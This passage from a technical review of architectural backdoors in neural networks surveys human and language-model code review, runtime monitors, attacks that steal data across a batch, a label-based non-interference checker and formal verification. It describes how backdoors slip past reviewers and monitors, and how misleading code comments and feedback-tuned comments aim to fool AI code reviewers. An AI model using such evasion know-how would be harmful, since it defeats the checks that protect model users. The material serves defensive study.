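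According to the abstract, developers preferred the backdoored model in 33% of cases, which is 12 of the 36 comparisons that included one. The two networks in each pair had different architectures, so this result doesn't show that people avoid backdoors. All seven people who compared a backdoored MobileNetV2 with a clean MNASNet chose MNASNet, but they may just have liked it better. All ten people who compared a clean ViT with a clean MobileNetV3 chose ViT, so preferences could be just as one-sided without a backdoor. Participants mostly explained their choices by simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The few who noticed a backdoor at this stage quickly dismissed it.

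The table shows what happened after the warning.

| Network | Times shown | Backdoor found | Harmless part suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight clean networks | 25 | – | 10 |

Participants found the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings, which matches the 37% in the abstract. The figure in the paper's text is 10 out of 55, but 25 of those viewings were of clean networks. In about half of the successful cases, the participant had little confidence in the answer.

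Detection rates varied widely between backdoors. People found those in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in 8 of 11 viewings, and the other four in 3 of 19. The GoogLeNet backdoor reacted to the network's output, not to the image. The one in Swin Transformer used letters from other alphabets that look like a Latin "x", so a line that seemed to change one variable changed another. The editor showed a warning about the unusual characters, but five of the six people who saw this network still missed the backdoor. A program that rejects such letters would have caught it every time.

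False alarms were as common as discoveries. Participants suspected something in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean networks, or 40%. They often pointed to harmless code that loads trained weights from a web link or rescales images with fixed numbers. Questioning the link was reasonable, since downloaded weights can contain a backdoor of their own. At these rates, reviewing 1,000 networks, one of which had a backdoor, would raise about 400 false suspicions and probably miss the real one.

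### Fourteen reviewers of vision-language code

Vision-language models work with both pictures and text. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for these models in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*. When a chosen word or character appears in the text, the added code shifts the model's internal values in a fixed direction, which can make the model refuse a harmless question or name the wrong brand of car.

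Fourteen people reviewed the code: one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. They received clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about pictures, and BLIP, which the researchers used for image search. For the first 15 minutes, they did not know about the backdoors and chose the version of each model they preferred. The researchers then described the kind of backdoor that might be present and gave them five more minutes to find it.

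Eight of the 14 people preferred the backdoored version of Qwen3-VL, and ten preferred the backdoored version of BLIP. Their reasons included coding style, how the file imported other code, and apparent extra features. Nobody raised a security concern. After the warning, one person found the backdoor mechanism in Qwen3-VL and nobody found it in BLIP, while several people flagged harmless parts.

This is a better test of whether a backdoor puts people off, because both versions came from the same model. It apparently did not, but the result doesn't show that the added code attracted them either, because a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time if all 14 people had chosen at random.

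### What such small samples can support

The two studies followed a similar procedure, but several differences affect the results.

| | Study of image classifiers | Study of vision-language models |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 14 |
| Choice offered | Two different architectures | Two versions of the same model |
| Time before the warning | 1 minute per network | 15 minutes for four files |
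| Time after the warning | 2 minutes per network | 5 minutes for four files |
| Backdoored version preferred | 12 of 36 | 18 of 28 |
| Backdoor found after the warning | 11 of 30 | 1 of 28 |
| False alarms | Counted, including on clean networks | Mentioned but not counted |

The gap between 11 of 30 and 1 of 28 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could have several causes, since the studies used different backdoors, files and time limits. Time was especially short in the second study. The backdoor took about 19 lines, which Briglia and colleagues put at less than 1.5% of the Qwen3-VL code, so the file must have had well over 1,000 lines. A participant who divided the 20 minutes evenly among the four files would have had to read about four lines a second to finish this one.

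The samples are too small to give a reliable detection rate. Even if all 30 viewings in the first study were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 55%, and they were not independent, because the same few people did all of them. Both groups of researchers acknowledge this and present their results as anecdotal or qualitative. The studies show that a backdoor can get past people who know machine learning and have a few minutes to look, but they provide little evidence about whether it would get past a security specialist with a whole day and better tools.

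Neither study tested the kind of weakness that a search such as EVAS selects. Some networks in the first study, including EfficientNetV2 and MNASNet, came from architecture search, but people wrote the code and the researchers added the backdoors by hand.

### Narrowing down what to read

If an official copy of the code exists, a reviewer can use a program to list the lines that differ from it rather than read whole files. In the vision-language study, this would have reduced the code to review from more than 1,000 lines to a few dozen. The participants had both versions, but Briglia and colleagues mention only a standard code editor, not a comparison tool. The method works less well for popular networks that have many legitimate variants. Langford and colleagues note that widely used implementations of ResNet-18 differ from one another and from the original design.

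They also describe a method that needs no official copy. Retraining changes what the values in a hidden layer mean, so a trigger detector has to use values that the attacker can interpret in advance, such as the input, the final output or the result of a layer with frozen weights. A reviewer can follow these few values through the code and skip the parts that never use them.

This method would probably have exposed the backdoor in Qwen3-VL. The backdoor's detector sits in a layer more than halfway through the network, where it compares the numbers that stand for the words in a question with a stored trigger. There is little reason for a model to use the original words again so late. The method also covers backdoors like the one in GoogLeNet, which a check of the paths from the raw image would miss.

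Langford and colleagues also suggest banning long chains of operations without weights, except for known harmless ones such as the Mish activation function. A list of forbidden detectors would not work, because there are too many ways to build a detector. A random search found 1,067 exact ways to make a single basic logic gate from four standard operations.

For cases where doubts remain, the paper proposes a "weight sandbox", which adds small trainable layers before and after the model. The front layer changes the input slightly, so the attacker's trigger no longer matches the pattern that the backdoor's detector responds to. In one place the paper says that this stops the backdoors and preserves accuracy, and in another that it only partly disables them and slightly reduces performance. It gives no figures. In the paper's example, the front layer recolours every pixel by the same rule.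 A checkerboard would still be a checkerboard, so a detector that responds to contrast rather than exact values might still react.

Briglia and colleagues monitor the running model instead of the code. Their monitor measures how much the internal values change from each layer to the next and raises an alarm when the pattern differs from that of normal inputs. It detected all 500 triggered questions to Qwen3-VL and 92.4% of the triggered searches in BLIP, with false-alarm rates of 2.6% and 9.9%. Those rates are high for a busy service. If one question in 10,000 contained the trigger, the Qwen3-VL monitor would raise about 260 false alarms for each real one. The alarms can still be useful because the researchers could trace 499 of the 500 real ones to the trigger word. But they tuned the monitor to their own backdoor and expect that an attacker could weaken the signal by spreading the change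 over several layers.

### Language models as reviewers

People are also too slow to check every public model. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) found about 45,000 model repositories that run their own code when a user loads the model. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take more than 11,000 hours.

In January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave their six backdoored networks and two clean ones to GPT-3.5 and Bard, chatbots from OpenAI and Google. When they asked whether anything looked suspicious, Bard identified three of the six backdoors and GPT-3.5 none. Bard also flagged 23 harmless parts across the eight networks, and GPT-3.5 flagged 59. When they asked directly for a backdoor, Bard again identified three, with nine false alarms, none of them on the clean networks, while GPT-3.5 identified one. Adding a definition and an example of a detector to the prompt did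 not help, and Bard then identified two.

Only Bard outperformed people, although the abstract says that language models did. Over the three questions, Bard identified the backdoor in 8 of 18 attempts (44%), compared with 37% for the participants. With only six backdoors, this difference is very weak evidence that Bard is better than people at the task.

Both chatbots are long out of date. The newer tests use ordinary software. In the most demanding one, *CyberDual*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents hide exploitable memory bugs in 14 widely used C and C++ libraries, then asked other agents to find and repair them. They scored each review by rerunning the attack on the resulting code. The table shows how often the attack still worked.

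| Where the attacker hid the bug | Attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-6-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one ordinary change | 349 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| In an imitation of the project's real fix | 312 | 13.9% | 13.3% | 5.4% |
| Among 50 to 199 real changes | 427 | 24.4% | 17.1% | 19.4% |

Overall, each of the three reviewers caught between 85% and 91% of the 1,088 attacks, and only 28 attacks got past all three. A reviewer from a different company caught about two thirds of the attacks that a Claude reviewer missed, so it is worth using models from two companies.

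Sonnet 5 caught 80% of the same 143 attacks when it saw the project's full recent history, and 90% when it saw only the edited changes and the changes that depended on them. A reviewer of architecture code would probably also do better with just the model definition and the code that feeds it than with a whole repository.

GPT-6-Sol did even better when judged only on whether it rejected the change, which is all that someone deciding whether to download a model needs to know. In 79 of its 100 misses, it rejected the change but repaired the wrong code, so it let at most 21 attacks (2%) through without a repair. However, in about nine in ten of those 79 cases, its report never mentioned the planted bug. A reviewer that rejects bad code for the wrong reason may also reject good code, and the catch rates don't measure this because they cover only changes that contained an attack.

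False alarms can be a serious problem. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested three open-source models on 224 files, and all three flagged a good deal of harmless code. In *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, a test by the software company Quesma, 11 of 14 models never raised a false alarm about one clean program, but two did so in every run.

These results may not carry over to architecture code. A memory bug breaks a rule that software can check, and exploiting it makes the program crash. A trigger detector runs exactly as written, so the reviewer has to work out what it is for. Hidden backdoors in compiled programs are a closer comparison, and the models were worse at finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 found 49% in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, although machine code is also much harder to read than source code.

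### Code written to mislead the reviewer

An attacker can also write comments that make bad code look safe. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested this on 100 short programs, each with one known flaw. Some comments claimed that a security team had already approved the code. Without comments, five commercial models found between 89% and 96% of the flaws, and three open models found between 53% and 72%. The misleading comments changed these rates by at most 5 percentage points in either direction, which was not statistically significant.

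Deleting all comments before the review made the weaker models worse because it removed helpful information too. A better method was to give the model the results of static analysis, in which a program checks code for known patterns of flaws without running it. This raised detection to 96.9%. For architecture code, an engineer could give the model the paths that a graph scanner has flagged, although the scanner's false alarms might mislead it.

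Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adjust them to the models' answers. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) found that comments refined with a detector's feedback fool it more often. Operators of automated reviewers should therefore limit how often an outsider can submit the same code and how much of the reviewer's explanation the outsider sees. They cannot enforce these limits if the attacker can run the same model privately.

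Attackers can also mislead reviewers through the code changes themselves. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, all 28 attacks that got past every reviewer were either incomplete copies of a real fix or hidden among many real changes. A backdoor in architecture code can similarly pass for one of the small changes that people routinely make to improve a network.

### Why searched architectures are harder to review

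A reviewer can ask an engineer who designed a network by hand why each part is there, but for a searched network the only answer may be that this version scored best. Langford and colleagues cite MobileNetV3, a compact network whose code includes a table of 15 rows with six numbers each. One row has a setting of 2.5 and the next has 2.3, and nothing in the code explains the difference. Searches that also optimise for speed on a particular chip produce many such irregularities, so an odd number or connection is little evidence of tampering.

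Langford and colleagues write that reviewers often suspect unexplained numbers, but their participants did so in only three of 55 viewings. The participants suspected unfamiliar techniques 11 times. Searched cells could therefore make review less effective, because a reviewer may either flag every unfamiliar connection or get used to them and stop checking. If reviewers stop checking, an attacker can hide a hand-made backdoor by rewriting it to look like the product of a search.

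An engineer can prevent much of this by keeping the search result separate from the code that builds the network. A DARTS result fits in 16 short entries, eight for each of the two kinds of cell, and each entry names an operation and the node it reads from. A small program can check that every entry uses an approved operation and a permitted connection. People then need to review the network-building code only once, however many cells the search returns. The same check can test a supplier's claim that a downloaded design came from a certain search space. The claim is false if the design contains anything that space does not allow.

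This excludes hand-written detectors, but the EVAS cell would pass, and neither a person nor a language model would find a suspicious line in it. An agent that can run programs could instead attack the trained network and compare it with a ResNet-18.

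## Proving that a model keeps users' data apart

People, language models and scanners can all miss a backdoor, so a clean result from any of them is only evidence that a model is safe. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) presents a checker that can prove one narrow property by analysing a model's computation graph, namely that no user's data affects another user's answer. The proof does not cover whether the answers are right.

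### How one request can reach another

A graphics processor works most efficiently on many inputs at once, so a model server usually collects requests from several users and runs them through the model together, which is called batched inference. The server stacks the requests into a table with one row per user, the model processes the whole table, and the server returns each row of the result to the user it belongs to.

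The model itself has to keep the rows apart. Most operations in its graph do this, but some can move numbers from one row to another. An attacker who controls the architecture can add such an operation that acts only when a trigger appears in the attacker's own request. The attacker then receives a copy of another user's answer, or the other user receives an answer meant for the attacker. A third version changes the model's internal values to steer what it writes. With the operation in the most effective place, this version made three language models repeat the user's question in 88% to 100% of answers, which would expose the question to anyone who can read the answer.

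The two copying attacks together added only 19 operations and 8 KB to Gemma-2B, a Google language model with more than 4,000 operations and a 5.7 GB file. But the attacker doesn't control who shares the batch, so it is hard to target a particular person.

Retraining from scratch would probably disable the trigger that Küchler and colleagues used, because that trigger depends on a number computed from the trained weights. But few people who download a language model retrain it, and a detector that reads the original words could keep working after retraining.

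### Non-interference

The property to prove is called non-interference. Suppose that $n$ users send the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and that $f_i$ is the part of the model's output that goes to user $i$. Non-interference means that

$$f_i(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n)=f_i(x'_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x'_n)$$

for every possible choice of the other users' inputs. If user $i$ sends the same request again, the answer must be the same whatever anyone else sends. A model that makes random choices can still give different answers, but other users' inputs must not influence them.

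Testing cannot establish this, because a trigger may be one input among trillions. The checker therefore follows labels through the graph instead of numbers:

1. It gives every number in user 1's request the label 1, every number in user 2's request the label 2, and so on. The model's weights get a neutral label because they belong to no user.
2. It goes through the graph one operation at a time and works out which users' inputs could have influenced each result.
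3. It compares the labels on the output with the expected ones. If user 1's answer carries any label except 1, the checker rejects the model. If every answer carries only its owner's label, the model passes.

Storing the full set of labels for every number would take a lot of memory, since 64 users can form $2^{64}$ different sets. The checker stores only the smallest and the largest label. When an operation combines two numbers with the labels $(a,b)$ and $(c,d)$, the result gets

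$$(a,b)\star(c,d)=(\min(a,c),\max(b,d))$$

A number labelled $(2,2)$ depends on user 2 alone, and one labelled $(1,3)$ depends on at least two users. The second label doesn't show whether user 2 also influenced the number, but this doesn't matter because mixing any two users' data is already a violation. Later operations can't remove the evidence of mixing, since a label's first entry can only fall and its second can only rise. The neutral label, $(+\infty,-\infty)$, leaves any label it is combined with unchanged.

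### A batch of two

Each kind of operation needs its own rule for labels. An operation that changes numbers one at a time, such as doubling them, leaves the labels as they are. Addition combines the labels of the two numbers added. Taking a maximum combines the labels of all the numbers compared, because any of them might have been the largest.

Suppose user 1 sends the numbers 2 and 5, and user 2 sends 7 and 1. The model doubles every number, then divides each result by the largest result in the batch, which is 14.

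| Step | User 1's row | Label | User 2's row | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 5 | (1,1) | 7, 1 | (2,2) |
| Double each number | 4, 10 | (1,1) | 14, 2 | (2,2) |
| Divide by the batch maximum | 0.29, 0.71 | (1,2) | 1.00, 0.14 | (1,2) |

Doubling keeps the rows apart. The maximum has the label (1,2), and the division passes that label on to every number in the batch, so the checker rejects the model. The leak is real, because if user 2 had sent 10 instead of 7, user 1 would have received 0.20 and 0.50. Dividing each row by its own maximum would keep the labels at (1,1) and (2,2), and the model would pass.

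Operations that select a row need more care. The checker can follow the selection exactly if the row's position is fixed, but if the position depends on a user's input or a random number, the rule has to cover every row the operation might select. This lets the checker find a dormant backdoor without knowing its trigger. The attacker's request determines which row the backdoor copies, so the result carries several users' labels even if no trigger is present.

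The same caution can lead the checker to reject a harmless model. Programmers often subtract the largest score from every score before applying softmax, which prevents overflow without changing the shares. Subtracting the largest score in the whole batch would also leave the shares unchanged in exact arithmetic, but the checker would find mixed labels and reject the model. That rejection is defensible, because computers round their results and the rounding would depend on other users' data. Küchler and colleagues do not report how often false rejections occur.

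### Leaks that nobody planted

Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on models from the ONNX Community on Hugging Face, a group that publishes models in the ONNX format. The group's 519 repositories with permissive licences contained 1,680 different model files of the kinds they wanted, about 1 TB in total. The checker proved 361 files free of leaks between users and found leaks in 269. Checking even the most complex models took less than 30 minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors and no graphics processor.

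The checker gave neither result for the remaining 1,050 files, or 62%. It can only give a result if the file is valid, every table of numbers has a fixed size, the batch is recognisable and there is a rule for every operation. Küchler and colleagues write that it supports many ONNX operations, but they don't give a total. They add that supporting all of them is difficult because the field changes so quickly.

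All the leaks came from dynamic quantization, an ordinary way to make models faster. Quantization replaces precise numbers with small integers, usually from 0 to 255. The "dynamic" version chooses the spacing between neighbouring values while the model runs:

$$\text{step}=\frac{\text{largest value}-\text{smallest value}}{255}$$

The leaking models set their rounding step from the largest and smallest values in the whole batch. If one user's values run from 0 to 2.55, the step is 0.01 and the model stores 1.23 exactly. If another user's request in the same batch contains the value 25.5, the step grows to 0.1 and the model stores 1.2 instead. This may slightly change the first user's answer, and the change carries information about the other request.

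Of the files with a verdict, 43% leak. The share among models in general is probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included 8-bit versions, which are the ones likely to use this operation.

In *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) exploited the leak, which Küchler and colleagues had thought a year earlier might be difficult to exploit. They recovered 99.6% to 100% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in another user's text, using test passages of up to 20 tokens from public datasets. The three language models were small, with 1 million to 135 million weights, and only the attacker and the victim shared the batch. The success rates exclude runs that took more than four hours, which on Wikipedia text were 4 of 100 runs for one general-purpose model and 12 of 100 for another.

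A live service would be harder to attack. When Foerster and colleagues sent one prompt to a commercial service 20 times, the probabilities it returned varied even at the setting that should remove randomness. That noise could hide a signal as small as a rounding error.

A simple repair is to choose a separate step for each token, which removes this leak entirely and can also be faster and more accurate. Most software for serving language models already does this for 8-bit integers, but ONNX Runtime, PyTorch and one mode of vLLM, a popular serving program, still used a single step for the whole batch by default. The checker therefore found a real flaw before anyone had demonstrated an attack on it, which is good evidence that its rejections deserve attention.

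### What the proof takes for granted

Each proof applies to one set of input sizes. An attacker could design a backdoor that works only with 16 requests in a batch, and a check with eight would miss it. The owner of a service therefore has to check every combination of sizes it uses. Eight batch sizes and ten text lengths would require 80 checks, or up to 40 hours at 30 minutes each. Padding requests to a few standard lengths would reduce the number of checks.

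The proof also depends on handwritten rules for each operation. If a rule omits a way that the operation mixes rows, the checker could certify a model that leaks data between users. If an operation has no rule, the checker returns no verdict, which is safer.

The proof also assumes that the server runs the graph that the checker examined. Tampering with the export or the compiler would break this assumption, but so can ordinary bugs. *OODTE* (2025) tested the ONNX Optimizer, a tool that simplifies graphs before use, and found that it changed the output in 34 of 130 cases. Those changes may not have mixed users' data, but they are a good reason to check the file after optimisation.

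Even a correct graph can leak users' data if the program running it mishandles it. In *Here is a GIFT*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) took control of a vLLM server and made it use the first user's stored data for everyone. Two users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!". Checking the graph would not have helped, because the model's own operations were harmless.

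Shi and colleagues propose tracking who owns the data while the model runs. A small monitor controls the graphics processor and blocks any operation that would mix two users' data. The monitor reduced the number of requests a server could handle by at most 4.1%, or 10.7% in a version that also hides the data from the service's operator. It has rules for 29 families of operations. People write these rules, and a program then compares them with the operations' code, which makes an oversight less likely. Neither this monitor nor the checker covers side channels such as differences in response time.

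Isolation between users is also only one part of security. The checkerboard branch described earlier reads a picture and changes the answer for that same picture, so every label still refers to a single user and the model passes. A network built from the EVAS cell also passes. A certified model can therefore misclassify any input that contains a trigger, as long as it doesn't use another user's data to do so.

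### Proving that the answer stays right

Formal verification of a model's outputs addresses that wider problem. The usual question is whether a small change to an input can change the answer. For a picture $x$ that the model classifies correctly as $c$, a verification tool tries to prove that

$$f_c(x')>f_k(x')\quad\text{for every other class }k\text{ and every }x'\text{ with }|x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon$$

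Here $f_k$ is the model's score for class $k$, and no value $x_j$ in the picture may change by more than $\varepsilon$. PGD searches the pictures within this limit for one that the model misclassifies, but it can miss one that exists. A proof shows that there are none.

The most successful tools calculate a guaranteed lower limit for the correct class's lead over the others. A positive limit completes the proof. A negative limit may be below the true minimum, so the tool splits the problem into cases. Many networks contain units that either pass a number on or replace it with zero, and fixing what one unit does in each case makes the calculation more precise. A limit of −0.2 for the whole region might become +0.1 in one case and +0.3 in the other, which together prove the claim. But each split can double the work, and 20 undecided units have more than a million combinations. Tools can skip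 most combinations, but large networks have far more than 20 undecided units.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools, each run on a single rented machine. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks entered, but a network's listing there does not mean that a tool settled every question about it.

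| Network | Weights | Input values that could vary |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Image generators joined to a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

The number of weights therefore doesn't reliably predict how hard a model is to verify. The image generators were large, but only five inputs could vary, and some of the questions about VGG-16 concerned a single pixel. The vision transformers were tiny because their designers had limited them to two or three layers to make verification possible. They classified only about 60% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the tools had 100 seconds to prove that changing each value by at most 1/255 was harmless.

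For comparison, the files in the Hugging Face analysis averaged about 600 MB. At one or two bytes per weight, that is several hundred million weights, although many of those files got no verdict. The label checker can handle files this large because it tests only whether one number can affect another, not by how much.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) adapts methods for dividing the training of large models among processors, with the aim of verifying larger networks. This should help with memory, but adding processors does not stop the number of cases from doubling.

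Verification tools also contain errors. In the main part of the competition, under the strictest scoring, three of the seven tools gave a total of 62 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Most came from a tool that relies on sampling and offers no strict guarantee. The winner, α,β-CROWN, gave no such answers. It proved 1,493 claims and found counterexamples to 1,082. Because of rounding, some counterexamples worked on one kind of hardware but not on another.

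Even a correct proof would rarely reveal a backdoor, because the trigger can lie outside the region the proof covers, just as it can in adversarial training. A tool could instead check every colouring of a 3×3 patch, but it would need a separate proof for each of the patch's 900 possible positions in a CIFAR-10 picture. Many networks without a backdoor might also fail this check, since a well-chosen patch can fool them too. Childress and colleagues call formal verification promising but name size and complexity as barriers, particularly when the compiled model differs from its source.

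### Checks during the search

Isolation is easy to guarantee when the search space is built from a few operations. If every operation keeps the rows apart, so does every network built from those operations. An engineer can therefore check the eight DARTS operations and the fixed parts of the network once, and cover all 10<sup>18</sup> architectures. The check has to use the operations as they behave after training, because batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values, uses averages over the whole batch during training but stored averages afterwards.

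A search space whose operations are less regular needs a check for each candidate. Some mixture-of-experts models, which send parts of the input to specialised subnetworks, break isolation because the choice of subnetwork depends on the whole batch. The check doesn't require trained weights, so it can run before training. At the 30-minute limit, checking 1,000 candidates would take about three weeks on one machine, though the small networks in most searches should take far less time. Checking only the final model is faster still, but if that model fails, the engineer has to repeat part of the search.

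Labels could also enforce other rules about which data may affect which results. The checker already marks numbers that depend on a random choice, so with a small change it could reject any architecture whose answers are partly random. This would catch the noise layer that Saxena and colleagues added to ENAS. A bank could give an applicant's name one label and the rest of the application another, then reject any architecture in which the name can affect the decision. This method cannot verify accuracy or robustness, because they depend on how strongly one number affects another.

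Language models learn by predicting the next word, so an architecture with access to that word would get an excellent score but be useless in practice. A search could use labels to detect such architectures. If each word's label is its position in the text, the prediction made after the third word may carry the label (1,3) but not (1,4). The checker would need a special rule for ordinary transformers, because they include later words in their calculations and then multiply those words' contribution by zero. A checker that ignored the zeros would reject every ordinary transformer.
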